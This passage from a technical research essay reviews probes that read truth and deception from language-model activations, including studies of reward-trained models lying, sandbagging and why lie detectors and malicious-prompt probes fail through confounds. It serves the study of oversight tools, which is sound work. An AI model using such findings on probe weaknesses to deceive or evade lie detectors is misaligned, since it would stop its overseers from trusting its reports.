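Scott Emmons pointed out in 2023 that much of CCS's performance comes from the contrast pairs. In the original experiments, the first principal component of the normalised differences had 70.1 percent accuracy, nearly the same as the 71.2 percent for CCS, although it doesn't use the logic of negation. Farquhar and colleagues largely agree. They found that k-means and the principal component did about as well as CCS in Chinchilla and varied less between runs. CCS and the principal component also gave the same answer more often than two unrelated methods with their accuracies would. Pairing is valuable because it lets the researcher decide how the two texts should differ, which is a weak kind of supervision. The failures are also less specific to CCS, since the random words and Alice's opinions misled the simpler methods too.

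Another reply is that truth may well be the most prominent feature in better-chosen data. Burns and colleagues found that CCS could sometimes do well with a single contrast pair, so the direction can't have been hard to find. Laurito and colleagues also could not reproduce the failure with Alice's unstated opinion in Mistral-7B. The examples of Alice's behaviour misled the model, whose own accuracy on texts about companies fell from 96 to 39 percent. But the first principal component still classified practically all of these texts correctly, and no CCS probe adopted Alice's answers. CCS was meant for cases like this, in which a model's output is wrong but its activations still contain the right answer. Laurito and colleagues suspect that Alice's opinion was more prominent in Chinchilla because Chinchilla is much larger. If so, the problem could get worse as models grow.

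Schouten and Bloem offer a way to check the data without labels. They look for directions along which the two activations in a pair have opposite scores, and rank them by the average of

−(w·x⁺)(w·x⁻)

after normalisation. In the notation used here this is |c|² along c and |q|² along q, so the top direction is still the longer one. But the method returns the whole ranking. If one direction stands far above the rest, the pairs probably isolate a single feature, and these were the data sets on which CCS worked reliably. A flatter ranking is a warning. For a set of questions about everyday causes and effects, two directions stood out. The top one tracked whether the suggested answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, and was no better than guessing at which answer was right. The second predicted the right answer 70 percent of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs.

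Nobody had deliberately added this feature, so the problem can also arise without artificial prompts. However, the ranking doesn't identify the feature, because a data set with a very prominent distraction would also have one direction far above the rest. Schouten and Bloem recognised the pleasantness feature only by reading the highest-scoring examples.

Collin Burns argues that even if several features satisfy the consistency condition, there may be few enough to list them all and find the one that represents what the model knows. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. The number of candidates may matter less than how often they disagree. Fifteen labelled questions would usually be enough to pick out truth from a thousand unrelated candidates, since each wrong candidate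 would have only about a 1 in 33,000 chance of matching all fifteen labels. But truth and "what well-informed people believe" give the same answer to nearly every question that people can label. Telling them apart requires questions that informed people get wrong, and human labels for those questions would also be wrong.

### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues proposed cluster normalisation to remove prominent features that are unrelated to truth. They average the two activations in each contrast pair. In the model above, every term containing a cancels, leaving only s·k and some noise. A clustering algorithm can then separate the pairs by s without any information about truth. Within each cluster, they normalise the "Yes" and "No" sides separately.

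If right answers are balanced in the Spanish cluster, the average "Yes" activation is u + k + q and the average "No" activation is −u + k − q. Subtracting each average from the matching activations leaves only y·c and noise for "Yes", and −y·c and noise for "No". This removes the term that survived ordinary normalisation, however long q is.

These were the accuracies on sentiment in Mistral-7B:

| Added to the prompt | Probe | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation |
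|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Random words | First principal component | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% |
| Alice's stated opinion | First principal component | 68% | 69% |

Laurito and colleagues used cluster normalisation only in training and normalised the test data in the ordinary way, so the improvement comes from a better direction, not from cleaner test data. The method usually helped across six models and several layers, more with random words than with opinions. In Phi-2, a small model, it made the probes worse when the prompt contained Alice's opinion. It also did not reduce the sensitivity to instructions, where there was no separate feature to remove.

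It follows from the derivation that if the unwanted feature correlates with the right answer, normalising within clusters also removes part of the truth signal. Suppose that 90 percent of the Spanish passages are code and 90 percent of the English ones are prose. Then y averages 0.8 in one cluster and −0.8 in the other, and only 36 percent of the variance along c remains. If the confounding is perfect, none remains. The method therefore helps with features that are prominent but unrelated to the concept, which is where supervised probes least need correction.

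Cluster normalisation also requires the unwanted feature to form visible clusters in the pair averages. This may explain a negative result from Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B which of two solutions to a maths problem was better, after a sentence in which a professor endorsed one solution's answer, chosen at random. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve either CCS or the principal component. Alice's opinion was always one of two fixed sentences, which are easy to tell apart, but the professor named a different number in each problem, so whether the professor agreed with the first solution may not have split the averages into clusters.

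### Unsupervised probes in 2025 and 2026

The difficulty persists in newer work. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) trained probes at every layer of models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. Supervised probes improved smoothly with depth and levelled off about halfway through the network. Unsupervised probes improved abruptly at some layer, which came earlier in larger models. A first principal component should behave this way if the wanted feature grows gradually from layer to layer, because the component switches to that feature only once it accounts for more variance than any other.

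Canavan and colleagues ran the broadest set of tests. They compared CCS, principal components, several ways of prompting the model, and a probe trained with labels on the easier task of comparing the sizes of numbers. When they added the professor's opinion to the maths problems, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. None of these changes correlated with the right answer, so the differences in their effects probably reflect how prominent each one was.

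Their tests on existing texts are more worrying. One set consisted of political statements with uncorrelated labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. All the methods tracked leaning when the prompt was about leaning, and nearly all of them still tracked it better than accuracy when the prompt was about accuracy. In comments from news sites, most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt was about explicitness. Training on labels from the easier task did not prevent either failure.

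These results may even overstate how well the unsupervised probes work. Canavan and colleagues chose the layer where CCS did best on unmodified maths problems, and they used test labels to decide which side of each probe meant "true".

Unbalanced training data adds another problem. If "Yes" is the right answer to every training question, y never varies, and normalisation should remove c along with the answer word. On maths solutions, CCS and principal components got significantly worse when all the training examples were correct. But they did about as well as with balanced data, or better, when all the examples were incorrect, which the simple model doesn't explain. On sequences of computer commands, where the task was to spot malicious ones, no method that used the training data exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 once at least 99 percent of it was safe. The results were already poor with balanced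 data, which the team's summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), attributes partly to prominent features such as length. When the team mixed maths problems with political opinions, some unsupervised methods simply learned to tell the two subjects apart.

Methods that don't use probes can fail for a related reason. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. To test the method's limits, the study defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, without giving the model this definition. The method did no better than chance, because mentioning the sun is not part of the model's concept of a good poem.

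Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first trains a probe on both the CCS loss and labels from the easier task. The second combines up to 256 random probes or principal components, in the hope that the wanted feature is among them even if it isn't the most prominent. When the prompt asked for accuracy, ensembles of principal components were the only method whose predictions matched factual accuracy better than political leaning, but they did not have the same success on the news comments.

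## What probes on real models have been found to track

In many of the experiments so far, researchers planted the confound themselves, as Kumar and colleagues did. Most lie detectors were trained on data without a planted confound, so when one does badly on a new source, a shortcut is only one possible cause. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* recounts that Levinstein and Herrmann showed that early truth probes failed on negated statements, and that Marks and Tegmark suggested these probes might have found something that merely correlated with truth in their training data. But a probe would also fail if the network did not represent the concept on the new source, or represented it along a different direction. Sometimes the labels are at fault, because "deception" is defined differently in the two data sets.

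These explanations lead to different predictions. If the concept is absent, a probe trained on the new source should fail too. If the concept lies along another direction, a probe trained on the new source should work, but the old probe should perform close to chance. If the old probe learned a shortcut, it should do well where the confound still agrees with the label. Where they conflict, it should do worse than chance if the confound is the stronger of the two.

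### Reversing a correlation

One can therefore test for a suspected confound by building data in which it always has the opposite sign to the label. In the running example, a probe trained at ρ = 1 and tested only on English code and Spanish prose would have an AUROC near zero.

A reversal test shows which contribution to the score is larger, but not by how much. If k were 0.9 times as long as c, the AUROC on the reversed data would be 0.84, and at 1.1 times it would be 0.16, although the two probes point less than 6 degrees apart. A probe with an AUROC near 0 can therefore still contain much of the concept, and one with an AUROC near 1 can still contain some of the confound. The test also can't identify the confound if something else is reversed along with it.

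### Eight lie detectors and fifteen personas

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) apply this test to lie detectors most fully, in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They put yes-or-no questions to three language models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered every question once as a helpful assistant and once in the role of someone who rejects the relevant facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a wizard from Harry Potter. The study used 15 personas and 1,486 questions, and collected 8,916 responses. They count a response as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as the default assistant, even if the persona would believe that response.

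In this data, the system prompt, the instruction that sets the model's role, predicts the label perfectly. A probe that only detected "you are a staunch flat-earther" would get every example right. The researchers made a second version that paired the persona's prompt with both the true and the false answer, so the prompt carries no information about the label.

They tested eight published probes, one of them in two versions. All are linear and differ mainly in their training data. Three further test sets each reverse one suspected confound:

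- **Likelihood.** Models usually find true answers more probable. In the persona data, the honest response was the more probable one in 83 percent of pairs. The test set is a quiz that gives points for wrong answers, and after 16 rounds of mostly wrong answers the model found the wrong answer more probable in every pair.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The true answer contradicts her belief and the false one matches it.
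- **Instruction compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false answer is "[11]", which follows it. Other examples require round brackets, so a preference for one kind of bracket can't decide the result.

These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 means that the probe ranks every true answer above every false one:

| Training data of the probe | Original prompts | Persona's prompt for both | Likelihood reversed | Persona belief reversed | Compliance reversed |
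|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after "be honest" or "be untruthful", principal component | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Facts after "be honest" or "be dishonest", logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play scenarios with a motive to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
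| Answers to the follow-up "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| DolusChat, a large set of paired honest and dishonest replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" Yes or no | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" Yes or no | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of the older probes look usable with the original prompts, but two of the good ones fall below chance when both answers follow the persona's prompt. The average over all ten probes was 0.78 with the original prompts, 0.68 with the persona's prompt for both answers, and 0.80 with the assistant's prompt for both. The drop apparently depends on which answer the prompt favours. Making the model read an answer it would not have given under that prompt doesn't seem to explain it, because using the assistant's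 prompt for both answers does the same.

Every older probe fails the compliance test except the one trained on "Are you being deceptive?", which also ranks answers the wrong way round on the original data. The model probably assigns a higher likelihood to complying answers, because the prompt has just mentioned the bracket, so this test may reverse likelihood as well. But likelihood can't fully explain the failures, because three of the probes score at least 0.98 when likelihood is reversed and no more than 0.14 when compliance is reversed.

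It is less clear that "compliance" is the right name for what these probes track. The plain-text probe learned from statements about cities and Spanish words, with no instructions to obey or break, and it still scores 0.07. The researchers hypothesize that training models to be honest makes a dishonest statement a kind of violation, so dishonesty and non-compliance end up close together in the activations. The probe may instead detect mistakes of any kind, and a wrong bracket is a more conspicuous mistake than a wrong sum. Either explanation is plausible given how weak lying was among the 37 features compared earlier.

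Failing the compliance test also doesn't predict failure with personas. The DolusChat probe has the lowest compliance score in the table but the best persona score of the older probes. A rule about brackets may be too different from an instruction to be a flat-earther for one test to predict results on the other.

The failures also vary between models. On Gemma 3, the DolusChat probe passes the compliance test with 0.99, and on Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passes all three tests with at least 0.99. Yet the second probe scores 1.00 on Gemma 4 with the original prompts and 0.17 when both answers follow the persona's prompt. The researchers conclude that another confound remains to be found. A simpler explanation may be that a model playing a flat-earther might answer "yes" to "Did you lie?" after a true statement about the globe, because its character would think the statement was a lie.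 On Llama, the same probe's score rises from 0.33 to 0.99 when the assistant's prompt replaces the persona's. If so, the probe works as intended but tracks what the active character would consider a lie.

### What the new probe had to learn

The new probe is a logistic regression trained on simple facts in three equally common formats. Two are affirmative and negated statements, which follow a request to state a fact. In the third, an instruction such as "always answer with No" requires the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. The training set includes both the false answer that follows the instruction and the true answer that violates it, each labelled by whether it is true.

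The third format supplies cases where compliance and truth conflict. If a true statement counts as complying with a request to state a fact, these cases make up one third of the training data, which lowers the correlation between compliance and truth to about 0.33. The forced answers also reverse the relation between likelihood and truth, because the models give the obedient false answer more than 99 percent of the two options' combined probability.

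The researchers acknowledge that the perfect scores on the three reversal tests are not surprising, since they designed the training data to separate these properties from truth. The persona results are more informative because the training data contains no personas. When the researchers built up the probe step by step, adding the forced answers raised the AUROC under the persona's prompt from 0.89 to 0.98, while adding the extra topic to the training data made no difference.

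An earlier step in the same comparison moved the plain-text probe from the last token of the statement to the marker that ends the model's turn. With the same facts and labels, this raised its score under the persona's prompt from 0.61 to 0.90. Part of what looks like a shortcut in the table's first row therefore comes from reading at a poor token position rather than from a confound.

A linear probe can recover the default assistant's view even while the model plays someone who rejects it, which rules out the explanation that the concept is absent. One probe also works for nearly all the personas, so truth is unlikely to have an entirely different direction under each. On Gemma 3, though, the new probe scores 0.90 under the persona's prompt, slightly below the DolusChat probe's 0.93, and only 0.69 for the Harry Potter wizard. Fictional characters gave the lowest scores on all three models.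 One of the wizard's questions is whether a winged horse is a living animal, and it isn't obvious that a model should keep the real answer separate from the fictional one.

### When the truth is also the required answer

A probe can score far below chance because its labels are ambiguous, even when the network still encodes the true value. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully if an ally asks and report the opposite if a rival asks. Each trial assigns the two values to a new pair of letters, so the letter the model prints is useless as a shortcut.

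If a truth probe is trained only on conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are the same on every example. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Both labels must give the same probe, as with the two researchers who wanted to detect code and Spanish from the same passages. On rival trials, the two labels are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the required answer must add up to 1. A truth probe that scores 0.01 on these trials is equally a required-answer probe that scores 0.99.

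Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals on every test trial. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials over three training runs, while a probe trained on both kinds of trial had 1.000. The second probe can't have reached that score by combining the required answer with the speaker's identity, because the truth is the XOR of those two and no linear probe can compute an XOR from its parts. The activations must still encode the truth itself, or something equivalent.

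The probe trained on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels. Since the prompt states the bit, the probe may just be detecting a copy of the input. Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model had to infer the bit, but no model deceived reliably enough in that version for the result to be conclusive.

Aliasing can cause a probe to invert, but it doesn't always. In two other reward-trained models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the probes trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. Even in the models where the probe ended up inverted, it had reached 1.000 at earlier layers. The reason may be that the answer the model is about to give moves the activations more in later layers, and so becomes the stronger of the two features.

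Training a new probe for each prompt or version of a model can make differences between the probes look like differences in the model. In the same game, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different instructions to deceive rivals. Probes trained separately on the ally trials for each instruction had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, which could suggest that some wordings make the truth harder to read from the model's activations. But a single probe, trained under a reference instruction and not retrained, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For one instruction, both probes scored perfectly on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials the newly trained probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe scored 0.986.

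Other researchers have reported similarly inverted probes. In one case, the average AUROC outside the training domain was 0.376 after reinforcement learning. Jayabahu argues that a score below chance is not enough to conclude that a model has learned to hide information, but doesn't claim that aliasing explains these results.

### Where the failure lies in the activations

A probe may miss information that is present in a model because its training data wasn't good enough to find it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a logistic probe on Llama-3.1-8B with 231 responses to role-play scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to lie. They then tested it on three other data sets. Its AUROC was 0.874 when a model that had hidden its use of insider information had to confirm or deny it, 0.706 when a trader reported to its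 managers on the same kind of deal, and 0.606 for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

They then reduced the activations to their first 100 principal components, the directions along which the role-play responses varied most. Probes trained on each new data set within these components scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the components still contained the concept, or at least something that predicts the labels.

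Next they looked for a smaller set of components on which the role-play data alone would give a good probe. Starting with none, they repeatedly added whichever component most improved the AUROC on the new data set, but fitted the probe's weights only on role-play. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average. On held-out examples the resulting probe scored 0.929 for the trader's reports and about 0.83 for sandbagging, nearly as good as probes trained on those data sets. Probes that used the same number of components, taken in order of variance, did much worse on both.

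The failure therefore seems to come from the direction the estimator selected. The 15 components with the most weight in the original probe included all of the first eight, which vary the most. The three searches together selected only one of those eight. As the running example showed, a penalised probe tends to put more weight on large coordinates, and here most of the large ones did not transfer.

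However, the search used labels from the new data sets to choose the components, and this can produce good transfer by luck. Even if deception in role-play and in sandbagging had nothing in common, each component would have about an even chance of having higher values go with deception in both data sets, and a search through 100 components could collect the ones that happened to match. Testing on held-out examples doesn't prevent this, because the match holds for the whole data set. The searches also disagreed, which is a little worrying. Only five components turned up in more than one search, and none in all three. If these components included a single general direction for deception, the searches would probably have overlapped more.

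A second experiment avoids the problem. For each component, the language model GPT-5-mini was given the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values, and it described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. It gave low ratings to components that mainly reflected words such as "Yes" and "No", and higher ratings to contrasts such as deflecting a question versus giving details. Yoo and Skapars ran this twice and kept the 19 components that got a 6, the highest rating given, both times.

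| New data set | Original probe | 19 interpreted components | Search using new labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader's report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 78% |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 25% |

Removing components that looked superficial closed most of the gap on the trader's reports without any labels from the new source, which is good evidence that the probe had learned a shortcut. On sandbagging, three quarters of the gap remains. The network may represent the concept differently there, or sandbagging may be a different concept, since a model that underperforms on purpose need not say anything false. These results come from one layer of one model and one small training set.

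### Data sets as confounds

Sometimes the confound is the identity of the data set. Detectors of malicious prompts are usually trained on several public data sets, many of which contain only attacks or only harmless text. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 such data sets, 11 of which had a single class. Any trait that identifies a single-class data set, such as the layout of an old corporate email, predicts the label even if it has nothing to do with malice. A separate classifier could identify an example's data set from the model's activations with up to 96.6 percent accuracy.

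Fomin's test trains the probe on all the data sets but one and tests it on the one left out. On Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 with this test. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) repeated the test with 29 data sets. The AUROC of its linear probe fell from 0.998 to an average of 0.814 on the seven data sets that contained both classes. With a fixed threshold, the probe classified 97.5 percent of one held-out set correctly but only 21.7 percent of another. On a set of harmless conversations in which a model uses software tools, this probe and four more elaborate ones each wrongly flagged more than 97 percent. They may have learned to treat that format as a warning sign, because one of the main sources of such conversations in the training data was 99 percent attacks.

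David and colleagues conclude that the probes learn a mixture of malicious intent and traits of particular data sets. This is plausible, and the algebra for ρ = 1 predicts it. But leaving out a data set removes both its layout and its kind of attack from training. A phishing email and a role-play jailbreak may not share one direction for "malicious", so a probe free of confounds could still do badly on a kind of attack missing from its training data.

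Fomin provides more direct evidence by retraining the probe without each data set in turn and comparing the weights. Between 28 and 44 percent of the most important features depended on a particular data set, meaning that their weights shrank sharply or changed sign when it was left out. This isn't conclusive, because weight can shift between correlated features with little effect on the classifications. Adversarial training, reweighting and projecting out the directions that identified data sets all failed to close the gap, perhaps because those directions partly overlapped with the ones used to detect attacks.

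A change of source is sometimes less harmful. Mishra and colleagues used probes to predict whether answers to medical questions were correct. AUROC fell by only about 0.03 when the probes were tested on another medical specialty and by about 0.10 when the writing style changed, while the loss on other collections of questions varied widely. The probes could easily have tracked specialty or style instead of correctness, but they mostly didn't.

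### A probe for horses that has never seen a horse

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tried to measure how much ordinary image probes rely on correlates of the label. They trained probes on a standard image network for 148 kinds of object. For each kind, they collected the probe's false positives, such as pictures without a horse that it had classified as containing one. They then trained a second probe to separate these from other pictures without the object. Although their training data contained no pictures of the object, the second probes detected it with 74 percent accuracy on average, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary probes. The average cosine between the directions of the two probes was 0.62, which the researchers take to mean that much of the ordinary probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations.

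The similarity between the two probes is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems, because the procedure partly produces it. Suppose the first probe used only the concept, and the noise were equal in every direction. Its false alarms would be the pictures whose noise happened to point far along the probe's direction, w. On average, they would differ from other pictures without a horse only along w, so a difference-in-means probe trained on them would recover the first probe even without a confound. In a real network, the "noise" along w must come from something in the picture, perhaps a meadow or a cow. The researchers are right that accuracy doesn't show whether the probe is detecting that or a horse, but the cosine doesn't measure how much of the probe is a shortcut.

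### Prompted lies and spontaneous ones

Most training data for lie detectors consists of lies that the model was instructed to tell. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) reports how a probe trained on DolusChat scored pairs of truthful and deceptive answers to the same question. The probe gave the deceptive answer the higher score in 90 to 100 percent of pairs when the researchers had prompted the model to deceive, but in only 53 to 72 percent when the model had deceived unprompted. The sample of unprompted lies was small, but chance could not explain the difference.

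A probe would behave this way if it had learned the marks of lying on command, or if it had learned a real kind of deception that differs from the spontaneous kind. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) cites work by Natarajan and colleagues in which different types of deception had different representations in the same model, although some overlapped heavily.

Some of the missed lies may be too subtle for any probe to detect, because the text barely distinguishes them from truthful answers. In one example, a logistics system has let explosives through its checks, and a religious leader asks how safe the shipments are. The "deceptive" answer praises the system and then reports the explosives, in almost the same words as the "truthful" one. The probe gave both a 9 percent probability of being a lie. In another, the deceptive answer claims that a food programme is meeting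 82 percent of its commitments, then admits that the last delivery was 40 percent short. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the missed lies as subtle, and a careful human reader might reject the "deceptive" label for some of them.

### Sarcasm, translation and the medieval peasant

The definition of deception matters even more in *Position*, by Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), which stress-tests two published deception probes. One probe was trained on facts stated under instructions to be honest or dishonest, and the other on role-play scenarios. Gupta and colleagues applied both to answers they consider honest. Some were sarcastic or came from a game that allows only wrong answers. In others, the model spoke as an alien or a medieval peasant who knew no better, recited a deceptive line as an actor, or translated one. The probes often flagged these answers as deceptive, and Gupta and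 colleagues conclude that the probes respond more to surface cues and framing than to any intent to deceive.

Whether a probe should flag a character's sincere false belief depends on what the probe is for. One study counts a medieval peasant's false belief as honest, while von Klinski and colleagues label a medieval physician's false belief as a lie because the default assistant has the correct information. A probe that flags both characters therefore fails the first study's test and passes the second's. The second definition suits someone who wants to protect users from false medical advice, but someone trying to catch a scheming model would probably choose the first.

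The sarcastic answers and the wrong-answers game are ambiguous in the same way, because their statements are false and a falsehood detector should flag them. Recital and translation come closer to isolating a shortcut, because the model only passes on a line that someone else supplied. But the line is still deceptive, and a probe might be responding to its content, its falsehood or the vocabulary of deceit. Separating intent from falsehood would also require testing answers that are literally true but meant to mislead.
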